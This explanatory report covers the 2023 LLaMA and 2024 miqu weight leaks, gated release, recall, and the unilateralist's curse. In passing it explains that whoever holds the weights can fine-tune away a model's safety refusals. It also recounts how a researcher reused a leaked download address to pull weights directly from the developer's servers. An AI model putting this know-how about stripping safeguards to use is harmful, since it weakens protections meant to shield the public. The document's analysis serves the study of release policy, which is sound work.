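# Leaks of gated model weights and whether restricted release can be recalled

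## Model weights, gated access and what recalling a release would mean

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer can keep them private, publish them for anyone to download, or share them with a limited group, such as researchers who apply and accept a licence or business partners under contract. Weights shared with a limited group have leaked in at least two well-known cases. LLaMA, which Meta offered to approved researchers, leaked within about a week of its release in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, nicknamed "miqu", leaked from an early customer in January 2024. Both cases feed a dispute about policy. If a developer cannot take weights back, then sharing them even with a few recipients may be a decision that several developers or some shared body ought to make together.

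### What the file holds and what its holder can do

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Training uses example data to adjust the weights repeatedly until the network gives useful outputs. The weights can then stay fixed. Anyone who has them, along with a fairly small amount of code that describes how the units connect, can run the model.

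Training a model takes far more computing than copying its weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger of these two openly released models took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. The result is a 60.8 GiB file of 116.8 billion numbers, which fits on a cheap memory stick and takes under nine minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. A copy works as well as the original, and anyone who has the file can make one without the developer's help.

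The file is that small partly because of quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers commonly keep weights at 16 bits each, and at that precision the larger OpenAI model would fill about 218 GiB. OpenAI stored more than 90% of the weights at an average of 4.25 bits, with four bits for the number itself and a quarter of a bit for its share of a scaling factor common to a block of 32. This lets the model fit on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller model runs on systems with as little as 16 GB. OpenAI quantised these models itself, but anyone who holds a model's weights can do the same, usually with some loss of quality. Quantisation matters for leaks because it reduces the hardware needed to run a large model, which is one of the few barriers left to someone who already has the file.

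A holder can also change what the model does by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of new examples so that the weights shift towards some new behaviour. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mention adapting a model to a minority language or to legal drafting. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. A developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting the weights late in training, and whoever holds the weights can adjust them again. Even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens the safety training by accident, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

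Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of it for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. Its internal safety group concluded that even these versions did not reach the company's "High" capability threshold. OpenAI was assessing its own product, though it took in comments from outside experts. The test still makes sense, because once the weights are out, a developer has to assume that people will remove the model's refusals and that only the limits of its capabilities will then limit the harm.

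Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that someone running a model on a personal computer or private cluster sends nothing back to its developer, so the developer can't monitor or moderate the use.

### The ladder of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options from fully closed to fully open, and most later writers have adapted its scheme. Five levels matter for leaks.

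At the most restricted level of access, the developer keeps the model internal. Bengio and colleagues give Google's Flamingo as an example. With hosted access, users send requests to a model on servers the developer controls, as with Anthropic's Claude 4, and never receive the weights. Developers can offer many services this way, including fine-tuning.

Partner-only access puts the weights on another organization's machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer, which sits on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes a press account of the delivery, in which an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. Few partners will get an armed escort, but the delivery shows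 that weights can be physically carried from one place to another.

Gated download goes further by letting approved applicants download the model weights and keep them on their own computers, usually under a licence. The first LLaMA is the standard example. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1 are the least restricted, since anyone may download them.

Published scales of model access tend to give little attention to gated release, and researchers disagree about how to classify it. Bengio and colleagues' table of access levels goes from fine-tuning via a developer's interface directly to open download, with no level for partners or approved applicants. Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice, which a developer can add to both hosted and downloadable models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary where weights become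 publicly available, which leaves gated weights on the safe side of it. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, define open models in a way that allows some restrictions on who may use them, and cite LLaMA as evidence that such restrictions are so hard to enforce that the weights "may effectively be available to the public".

### Three ways to take a release back

People who say that a developer "withdrew" or "pulled" a model may mean any of three things.

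The developer can stop supplying the model by closing the application form, ending a contract or removing the download page. This has some effect even for open models. Bengio and colleagues judge that when sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, the main public libraries of code and models, take a model down, they significantly hinder casual bad actors. Motivated ones look for a copy that someone stored or posted elsewhere.

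A developer can try to recall a release by getting recipients to delete their copies, which requires a list of the recipients and some hold over them. A developer with three contractual partners has both. One that approved several hundred researchers has the list and a licence, but the licence gives it little hold over anyone willing to break it. One that published the weights has no list of recipients and no hold over them.

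From here on, "recall" means ending all use of the model outside the developer's control, including use of copies already made, because anything less would not completely undo the release.

| Access | Stop supplying the model | Get copies deleted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Nothing to stop | No outside copies | Not needed |
| Hosted | Yes, by closing the service | No outside copies | Yes, closing the service achieves it |
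| Partner-only | Yes, by ending the contract | Can demand it of a few known holders | Only if every partner complies and no copy has leaked |
| Gated download | Yes, by ending approvals | Can ask every approved holder | Only if every recipient complies and no copy has leaked |
| Open-weight | Only with the help of hosting sites | Does not know who the holders are | No |

The table leaves out theft from the developer's systems, which can happen at any level of release. It also leaves out repair, a lesser remedy than recall. A company that hosts its model can correct a newly found flaw for all users at once, but one that has distributed the weights can only publish a corrected version and hope that holders switch to it.

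There is hardly any disagreement about the bottom row; the debate is over the two rows above it. OpenAI acknowledges in its gpt-oss model card that it cannot revoke access to the model after release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that open weights come with "no undo button". Kapoor and colleagues, who discuss the benefits of open models at length and find the evidence of added risk weak in several areas, also call open release irreversible.

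### Three claims that need separate evidence

Much of the argument about gated release conflates three claims: gated weights may leak, nobody can recall leaked weights, and nobody can verify that a recipient has deleted the weights, even if they never leaked.

Solaiman calls gating downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot see someone passing on a login or sending the file to a friend. She still considers gating a barrier, but how well it works must depend heavily on how many people have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the file. The chance of at least one leak is then about 3% with three partners and about 63% with a hundred approved researchers. Real recipients differ in care and motive, and nobody knows the true rate, but because the number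 of recipients matters, a finding about gated downloads does not automatically apply to partner-only access.

The claim that leaked weights cannot be recalled is much better supported, though most of the evidence concerns deliberate publication. It also holds for a leak once copies reach people the developer cannot identify. If a researcher sends the file to one colleague, who admits it and deletes the file, the developer may have contained the leak but cannot be sure. If containment fails, a leak can leave the public less protected than a planned open release would have. Bengio and colleagues warn of this for stolen weights, because a developer that intends to publish can test for misuse and filter dangerous material out of the training data beforehand, while weights meant to stay private may have had none of that preparation. A leak also cuts short whatever the developer hoped to learn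 before release. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage.

Deletion is hard to verify on ordinary computers. A developer can prove that a recipient has a copy by finding one, but to prove that none remains, it would have to search every disk, backup and cloud account the recipient ever used, and a copy on an unplugged drive leaves no trace. A recipient's signed statement that it has deleted the weights is therefore a promise, and its reliability depends on the recipient's honesty and the penalties for breaking the promise. Such a statement may be quite reliable from a national laboratory or a large cloud company.

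The last claim, that deletion is unverifiable, does not by itself make gated access irreversible. A step is irreversible if the actor cannot undo its main effects afterwards, whatever it then learns. If all the recipients of a gated model honestly delete it, the release has been undone, whether or not anyone can check. But the developer can no longer bring this about by its own act or know that it has happened. That loss is serious, particularly for rival companies or governments who would have to take the developer's assurance on trust, but it is smaller than the loss in the bottom row of the table. Calling gated access irreversible in the full sense also requires the first two claims, with a probability attached to the first.

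### Why irreversibility invites joint decisions

The usual argument for deciding such steps jointly comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In one of its examples, a sports team is planning a surprise birthday party for its coach. One player thinks it would be more fun to tell the coach in advance, and he lets it slip even though the others disagree. The player keenest on telling the coach decided for the whole team, and a larger team is more likely to include someone keen enough to do so.

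The unilateralist's curse arises when several parties can each take an action alone, and each acts if it estimates that the action's value to everyone is positive. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. As the group grows, the average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate drifts further above it, and a single positive estimate is enough for the action to happen. The group will therefore take harmful actions too often, even if no party is selfish and the estimates aren't biased towards optimism overall.

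Özcan and colleagues observe that, among developers with comparable models, one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. The same problem arises among the recipients of a gated model. Each has the file and can post it, so the recipient who believes most strongly in open access decides for all the others and for the developer. Hosted access avoids this second case because users never receive the file.

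Bostrom and colleagues find that the curse is milder but still present where actions can be undone, because the parties waste effort on reversing mistakes and some harm may occur before anyone notices. Irreversibility makes it "sharper". A company can shut down a hosted model that turns out badly, and everybody learns something that prior debate would not have told them. Requiring other companies' agreement beforehand would take time and bring little benefit. But if the mistake is permanent, the other parties' judgement can make a difference only before the act.

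When a group decides by majority vote, the result follows the middle estimate and ignores the outliers. A unanimity rule creates the opposite problem to the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic member can block something worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. As a precedent for voluntary restraint, they cite the 1974 agreement by a large group of American microbiologists to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines.

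Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own case. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their peers would have voted down, and Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers would probably have failed such a vote. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the 2016 paper, starts from that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that unilateral successes may simply be more memorable than the failures, and that scholars in earlier centuries were often too deferential, so a push towards acting alone did them good. Their case for joint decisions therefore applies where nothing else is already holding people back. Companies competing to get models to customers do not seem over-deferential, and they have commercial reasons to act first that Bostrom and colleagues' model leaves out, since it assumes purely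 public-spirited parties.

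## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. The models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, which was small for the time, and Meta compensated by training them on more text than was usual for models of that size. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reported that the 13-billion-weight model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 was more than ten times larger. A model that small could run on a single graphics processor. The paper rated the largest LLaMA as competitive with the best existing models, including Google's unreleased PaLM.

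All four were base models, which Meta had trained to continue a text but had not fine-tuned to hold a conversation or refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who obtained the files would therefore have few safeguards to remove.

### An application form and a personal link

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said the company wanted researchers without large computing budgets to be able to study large language models and work on known faults such as bias and false statements. Meta gated access to the model and released it under a non-commercial licence focused on research, which it said was to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It promised to consider applications case by case from academics, industry laboratories and people affiliated with government or civil society organisations anywhere in the world.

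Meta's public *LLaMA* repository on GitHub held the code for running the models and instructions for getting the weights. Applicants filled in a Google form, and Meta emailed those it approved a signed web address to paste into a short script that downloaded the files. A signed address contains a code that the server checks before sending anything. The server doesn't check who is using the address, so the address works for anyone who has it.

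Meta has not said how many people it approved. The only count comes from The New York Times (2023), which reported that Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company and soon had more than 100,000 requests. The figures suggest that Meta approved only a small share of applicants, but many of the requests may have arrived after it had chosen whom to approve, so the ratio is a poor measure of how carefully Meta checked them.

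The limited evidence available suggests that Meta vetted applicants lightly. The Decoder, a German AI news site, noted numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta gave access without much questioning. In another online discussion, one person who was given access wrote that the form had a compulsory field for earlier publications, that they had entered "None", and that the weights still arrived very quickly. These are anonymous anecdotes from successful applicants, and they can't show how many others Meta refused.

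### From 4chan to a second host

On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another rather than from a central server, so no single company can stop the sharing. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* quoted Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer who had compared the leaked files with the version Meta distributed and found they matched.

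Almost immediately after the leak, someone opened a pull request (a public proposal to change a project's files, which the owners may accept or refuse) on Meta's own project page. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that this person asked Meta to add the torrent link. A day later, another pull request was opened to add links to copies on Hugging Face.

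The most detailed account of the next few hours comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who helped spread the model. He gave The Verge an interview on 6 March and published the transcript on GitHub as shawwn (2023). The times and speeds that follow are his, and Meta has not confirmed them.

Presser began downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. He found the download script among the files that had already arrived, with the leaker's own signed address still inside it. The leaker had presumably pasted the address into the script, run it, and then made a torrent of the whole folder. The address still worked, and Presser used it to download the weights directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second, fast enough to get the full set in about 18 minutes. He then publicized the discovery and published his own script that used the leaker's address.

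Meta closed the address within about two hours. Presser then began copying the weights to R2, Cloudflare's storage service, because it doesn't charge for outgoing data. Most hosts would have billed him thousands of dollars if a great many people had downloaded the files. Ninety minutes later he had copied everything and pointed his script at the new host. His announcement passed 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model, though he gave no count.

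The notes to shawwn's script are broadly consistent with this. In them he put the full set at 235 billion bytes (219 GiB) and timed a download to a server in Chicago at 98 minutes, so people who started promptly could have finished before Meta closed the address. Copying the same amount in 90 minutes takes about 44 megabytes a second, which is unremarkable for a server. He had evidently downloaded the files before the address stopped working. His time estimates for the torrent differ, with 16 hours in the interview and about six in the notes, but a torrent speeds up as more people share it.

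Closing the address in two hours, in the middle of the night, was quick but made little difference, because it only removed a shortcut. The torrent had been circulating since before Presser found it, and he wrote in his notes that it wasn't going anywhere and that determined people could get the model without him.

Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing demands would be the main constraint on using the leaked models, since most people did not own a machine able to run the largest version. That constraint loosened within days. Presser had planned to try the 65-billion-parameter model on eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors of the time. On 5 March he added to his notes that a user had reported quantising it to eight bits per weight and running it on one A100, rented for $1.50 an hour.

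People outside Meta also fixed a problem in its sample code. Early users complained that LLaMA wrote badly, and Presser traced this to the code's settings for choosing each next word, which did nothing to discourage repetition. He published better settings on 7 March.

### Meta's statement and takedown requests

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged to Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the approach, saying that "the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness" (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research* (Guzman, 2023) reports that the company also said it would continue its open research practices.

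Meta began asking websites to remove copies on 6 March. Reports disagree about which site it approached first. Vice described the notice of Meta's request as a GitHub staff update that Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had passed on. But the notice appears on Hugging Face's own pages. In *Legal issue(s)*, a staff member who posts as osanseviero told users that Meta had requested a takedown, in nearly the same words that Vice quoted. Vice's version refers to a "published model" and Hugging Face's to a "published Space", the site's term for a hosted demonstration, so the staff probably posted one standard text on several pages. Meta's first requests therefore concerned Hugging Face, which complied.

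Two weeks later, on 20 March, OpSec Online, acting for Meta (2023), sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's repository, which contained a script for fetching the weights but not the weights themselves. OpSec alleged that most of the forks (copies of the repository made by other users) also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. OpSec also asked GitHub to take action against the account holder. Presser seems to have kept his account, since his interview transcript stayed up under it, with activity there as late as June 2024.

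### Whether Meta found the leaker

The signed address gave Meta a good lead. Presser guessed that the company kept a list of the addresses it had sent out and would only need to look up the one in the torrent. He doubted speculation that a Meta employee was responsible, because the company had been sending these addresses to outside researchers.

The Verge, Vice and CyberScoop reported the leak without naming the leaker or mentioning any penalty, and Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's source. Meta may have dealt with the leaker privately. The address may also have led to the wrong person, if an approved researcher shared the folder with a colleague who then posted it.

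Di Ferrante's comparison is relevant here too. If the leaked files matched the ones Meta gave to other recipients, then Meta had probably not marked each recipient's copy and could not have identified the leaker from the weights. Meta could trace the leak only because the leaker left the script in the folder. If the leaker had deleted it, Meta would have had several thousand suspects.

### The senators' letter

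On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread widely, given the "seemingly minimal protections" around its release. They also complained that LLaMA would write things ChatGPT refused to, such as a message asking for money from someone posing as the recipient's son.

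Much of the letter concerned how Meta had controlled access to the weights. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what criteria it had used to vet them, and what safeguards it had put in place to prevent a leak. They asked whether anyone had assessed the risk of a leak beforehand and whom Meta had consulted inside and outside the company. They also asked whether it had considered hosted access, or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment on Meta's own systems. Finally, they asked what Meta had since done to track the model's use and whether it had changed its policies. They set a deadline of 15 June.

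The senators asked the right questions but described the release less carefully. They called Meta's distribution "unrestrained and permissive", which fits an open release better than one with an application form and a licence. They also put "leak" in quotation marks and noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success, seemingly hinting that Meta had wanted the model to get out. Some people online had already said that Meta leaked it on purpose.

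There is little evidence that Meta wanted the weights to spread. If it had, it would have had no obvious reason to close the address at two in the morning or to send takedown requests three days after the leak. But Meta took 17 days to act against the repository from which thousands of people may have been downloading the model, and its public statement expressed no regret. Meta seems to have accepted the risk of a leak and not been much troubled when it happened. A risk assessment from before the release, if one exists, could show whether this is right, and the senators had asked for one.

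VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told a staff meeting that Meta remained committed to open science. Any written answers from the company do not seem to have become public. Some of the experts VentureBeat interviewed saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI in general. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, thought the release an acceptable risk because the LLaMA models were smaller and less capable than the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

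### Llama 2 and the wider gate

The letter did not make Meta more cautious about releasing weights. Within weeks, VentureBeat reported that Meta planned a version of LLaMA for commercial use. According to The Decoder, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the internal discussion about LLaMA's successor was mainly about how to release it.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for most commercial uses, and no longer required research credentials. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) described an acceptable use policy that prohibited illegal uses, harassment and fraud. The licence also withheld automatic permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which Fortune (2023) called an attempt to lock out rivals.

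Meta (2023) argued that opening Llama 2 was safer because thousands of developers could stress-test the model and find faults for the company to repair. It also cited the huge demand for the first LLaMA. It does not appear to have connected the decision with the leak, then or later. The leak may still have influenced it. As VentureBeat observed, the leak, rather than the official release, first gave developers around the world full access to a model of GPT quality, and Meta could watch what they built with it. But Meta might well have opened Llama 2 without any leak, since it had been publishing research openly for over a decade and the people in charge believed in doing so. In October 2025, after moving to the Canadian AI company Cohere, Joelle Pineau, who led the LLaMA release, was still arguing on a podcast from the research institute Amii that openness is essential to AI development.

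Meta's planned release of Llama 2 was better prepared than the accidental release of LLaMA. Before publishing Llama 2, Meta had internal and outside testers attack the model with hostile prompts and used the results in tuning it. It published both the tuned chat versions and base versions without this tuning, so anyone could avoid the safeguards by using a base version. Still, Llama 2 users could choose a model with some protection, an option that people who downloaded the first LLaMA in March did not have.

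Meta kept an application form for Llama 2, and the signed download URLs it sent out expired after 24 hours and a limited number of downloads, according to Meta's instructions for the model. These limits would probably have stopped Presser from using the leaker's URL. They would not have prevented the torrent, because the leaker had downloaded the weights legitimately.

### Four thousand recipients

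With so many recipients, a leak was likely even if nearly all of them were trustworthy. If each of the 4,000 had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of posting the files, the chance of at least one leak was about 98%. To reduce that to 5%, each recipient's chance would have had to be about one in 78,000, and no application form can show that a stranger is that reliable. Meta may have approved fewer than 4,000 people by 3 March, but with 1,000 recipients and the same one-in-a-thousand chance, the risk of a leak would still have been 63%.

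Better vetting would have helped, but the number of recipients mattered more. The leak is therefore strong evidence about wide gated releases but weak evidence about partner-only access, where a few recipients risk losing contracts and business relationships.

After the leak, the licence could still restrain companies that Meta could find and sue. Presser warned in his notes that anyone who used the weights to run a paid service should expect to hear from Meta's lawyers. The licence offered much less protection against someone who downloaded the torrent anonymously to send spam. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that this left the model "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it.

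Biderman had a different concern, telling The Verge that when people ignore a developer's good-faith conditions, others become less willing to share their work with researchers at all. Meta instead shared more, but a developer that took the risks more seriously could reasonably have moved to hosted access.

The leaker's reasons are unknown, but Presser explained his. He wrote that letting anyone experiment with such models might become dangerous within the next ten years, but "we're not there yet". He recalled that people had made similar warnings about OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and that no wide-scale harm had followed. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that week that every additional model in circulation was another chance for somebody to discover a dangerous capability. Presser may have been right about LLaMA, but he did not need agreement from Clark, Meta or anyone else to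 make the copy.

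## The miqu leak of January 2024

Ten months after LLaMA, weights leaked from a much smaller group of recipients. Mistral, a Paris start-up known for its open-weight models, had published Mistral 7B in September 2023 and the stronger Mixtral in December, but kept its best model at the time, Mistral Medium, as a hosted service. It had also given some early customers the weights of another model, which it never published, and one of those copies leaked.

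### An unknown account on Hugging Face

An account called miqudev posted the files on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. VentureBeat dates the posting to around 28 January 2024 and reports that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, put a link on 4chan the same day. However, the repository's commit history starts on 26 January, and the first model file has the same date. Few people probably noticed the files until the link appeared.

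The leaker's description, *miqu 70b*, was a few lines long and did not name the model's developer. In it, the leaker called the model the first in a "potential series" and told users to follow Mistral's prompt format, the pattern of markers that a chat model learns to expect around a user's message. The format was a clue to the model's origin because developers choose their own. The name may have been another clue. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

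Users then compared miqu's outputs with Mistral Medium's. One wrote on 30 January that the phrasing was the same, even in Russian (Dataconomy, 2024). This suggested that the two models were related, but there were other possible explanations. Some users on the Hugging Face page thought miqu was a blend of existing public models, and one guessed that somebody had trained a public model on text generated by Mistral Medium, which would have passed on its style. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that others suspected Mistral had deliberately leaked the model for publicity, since it had first released Mixtral as a torrent.

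The model performed well enough to attract interest. In early user tests, it matched or beat Mixtral in most comparisons, and only GPT-4 scored higher on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding.

### Mensch's account

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on 31 January in an X post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024). He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had trained and "distributed quite openly". Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, to start work quickly with "a few selected customers". Pretraining finished on the day Mistral released Mistral 7B, about four months before the leak.

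Part of Mensch's account can be checked. The leaked model has 69 billion weights and runs in standard software for Llama models, as expected of a model retrained from the largest Llama 2. Nobody outside Mistral can check the claim about the customer, and Mensch had an obvious interest in calling the model old. But a company trying to win customers would find it awkward to invent a story that blames one.

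Mensch's phrases "quite openly" and "a few selected customers" are hard to reconcile. Mistral had not offered the model to the public, so he presumably meant that it had given the weights to early customers without guarding them closely. He did not specify the number of customers or the contract terms.

Mensch did not call the model Mistral Medium. Many users still called it an early version of Medium, and Puter, which sells access to a descendant of miqu, describes the leaked files as Mistral Medium without qualification on its page *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5*. If miqu were an older relative of Medium, that would explain the similar phrasing just as well.

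### What a quantised copy gives away

The leaker posted three versions of the same model, compressed to different degrees. At 16 bits per weight the model would fill about 138 GB. The files on miqudev's page are 48.8, 41.4 and 25.5 GB, or roughly 5.7, 4.8 and 3 bits per weight. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the same page, one user wrote that Mistral had given some partners a quantised copy and that this was the copy leaked, with the two smaller files perhaps compressed further from the largest. Mensch's wording is consistent with this account, but also with the leaker having compressed the model. miqudev never posted a 16-bit version despite many requests, which suggests that the leaker did not have one.

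The precision that quantisation removes can't be recovered. Outsiders don't know how much quality miqu lost, because they have no original to compare it with. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) gives a rough idea from a much smaller model, Mistral 7B. When that model is cut to four bits, its average score on five sets of common-sense and science questions falls from 66.7 to between 60.3 and 65.3, depending on the method. Miqu's largest file kept more bits and used a different format, so its loss was probably close to the smallest of these drops, or smaller.

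The leaked files were hard to train further. Fine-tuning changes each weight by a tiny amount at a time, and the files stored weights on a scale with only a few dozen steps, so most changes would round to zero. A user called 152334H got round this by converting the largest file to the ordinary 16-bit format. The conversion didn't restore the precision already lost, but it let the weights take small adjustments and let common training software read them.

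152334H's *miqu-1-70b-sf* reports a check of the conversion that compared the outputs of the original and converted files on the same prompt. The first 22 words matched, and then the outputs diverged. The converted model answered about 75% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, so it was working.

Other people had already started to change the model by the time Mistral confirmed the leak. Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf*, a listing by a model-hosting company, dates the conversion to 30 January, a day before Mensch's post. Featherless' *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) dates an experimental fine-tune to 31 January, the day of the post.

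Mistral had distributed only a quantised copy of the model, and the 16-bit original apparently never got out. The page for one of miqu's descendants, wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, still listed the original as unreleased in August 2026. But the leaked copy was only modestly worse. People could still run and retrain it, and quantisation made the files small enough to use on a good home computer.

### Fine-tunes and merges

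Much of what users built came from merging, which combines the weights of trained models without further training. Some merges average the weights of two models, and others stack layers from both. Both methods need models of matching shape. Because Mistral had started from Llama 2, miqu matched the many public models built on Llama 2.

Wolfram made a 120-layer model with 103 billion weights by stacking overlapping blocks copied from miqu's 80 layers. *miquliz 120b GGUF* alternates miqu's layers with those of lzlv, a public model. *Senku 70B Full 2.4bpw h6 exl2* is a fine-tune whose maker reported an EQ-Bench score of 84.89. sophosympatheia's *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5*, one of the better-known models derived from miqu, is a merge for role-play and storytelling that its maker describes as uncensored.

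By April 2025 Hugging Face listed 25 fine-tunes and 50 merges of 152334H's conversion, although 152334H had by then attached a licence that forbade merging without permission. Some of the merges may be older than the licence, but people seem to have largely ignored 152334H's conditions, as the leaker had ignored Mistral's.

Merges and fine-tunes would have been the main difficulty for anyone who wanted to recall the model. Each one contains much of the leaked model, slightly altered and under another name, and removing the leaker's page would have left them all in place.

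### Mistral leaves the files up

Mistral did not ask for removal. Mensch, its chief executive, instead proposed an edit to the description on the leaker's page, titled "Might consider attribution". The leaker's account accepted the edit, and the page's history lists Mensch as a contributor. VentureBeat noted that he had not demanded a takedown, and The Decoder reported that the company appeared to have no plans to demand one.

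In a thread on the leaker's page titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one user asked for the files to be taken down, out of respect for Mistral's contributions and to avoid a precedent that would discourage other companies from sharing. The replies were mostly hostile. One person promised to upload the files again if they disappeared, and another was already putting them on a torrent. A third claimed that Llama 2 would not exist without the LLaMA leak, though Meta has never said so.

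Most of the comments under Mensch's edit praised him, and many asked for the 16-bit weights too, arguing that the model had already leaked. One user objected angrily that the model was stolen and unfinished, and that Mistral might have held it back because of faults nobody else knew about. The objection is reasonable, because a developer can warn its customers about faults in an early version, but people who download a leaked copy get no such warning.

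Mistral may have held back because the model was out of date by the company's own account, because a takedown would have annoyed the enthusiasts who had made the company popular, and because Meta's takedown requests the year before had not removed LLaMA from circulation. Mensch gave no reason, but he ended his post by telling readers to "stay tuned" for better models, so he was at least willing to use the attention.

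The original files were still on Hugging Face in April 2025. The evidence for 2026 is weaker, because it comes from a mirror of miqudev's page, dated 30 May 2026, which gives commands for downloading them but may have outlasted the page itself. Models derived from miqu were still available in August 2026, when Wolfram's merge was on Hugging Face, with 28 downloads in the previous month, and Puter was selling access to Midnight Miqu. Sophosympatheia had warned that miqu's descendants were suitable only for personal use, and added that "Mistral has been cool about it so far".

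The long survival of the files is weak evidence on whether a takedown can work, because Mistral never tried one. It does show that when the developer does nothing, copies stay up until people lose interest, and some copies of miqu stayed up after most of the interest had faded.

Mistral now seems to handle early access differently, at least for its most capable model. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that in October 2026 the company offered "privileged" partners, including security firms and state authorities, a private hosted service for testing the model's hacking abilities before it published the weights. Mistral has not linked this change to miqu. It planned to publish the weights three weeks later, and Pierre Stock, a vice president, said customers benefit because access to weights copied all over the internet is hard to cut off.

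### Whether the watermark led to anyone

A watermark in a model is a hidden pattern, in the weights or in the text the model produces, that lets the developer recognise a copy. If every customer's copy has the same watermark, it proves only that the model is Mistral's. To trace a leak to a customer, the developer must mark each copy differently, which is the aim of methods such as *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026). Mensch did not specify which kind Mistral had used.

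Mensch knew within five days of the first upload that the leaker worked for a customer. He may have learned this from the watermark, from asking Mistral's few customers, or from the employee's own admission. Commenters asked for the person's name, but Mensch did not give it, and the press accounts of the leak mention no penalty. It is therefore unclear whether the watermark identified anyone, and the case doesn't prove that watermarks work or that they fail.

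### The two leaks compared

| | LLaMA | miqu |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | About 4,000 approved researchers | "A few selected customers", number unpublished |
| Terms | Non-commercial research licence | Customer relationship, terms unpublished |
| What leaked | Four models at 16 bits per weight | One model at about 5.7 bits or fewer |
| Time to leak | A week after the announcement | At most four months after pretraining finished |
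| Means of tracing | Personal download address, left in the torrent by mistake | Watermark of an unknown kind |
| Leaker | Not named | Described as a customer's employee, not named |
| Response | Takedown requests, from three days after the leak | No takedown request; a joke about attribution |

Miqu took longer to leak than Meta's model, perhaps because it had fewer recipients, but the two times aren't directly comparable. The week for Meta's model is counted from when Meta opened applications. Mistral's customers may have received their copies at any point in those four months, so the leak could have come within days of delivery.

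Mistral seems to have had more success than Meta in tracing its leak, or at least Mensch was willing to describe the culprit. A developer with few customers has a short list of suspects even without a watermark, whereas Meta depended on the leaker's carelessness. Tracing the leak did not help either company get its model back.

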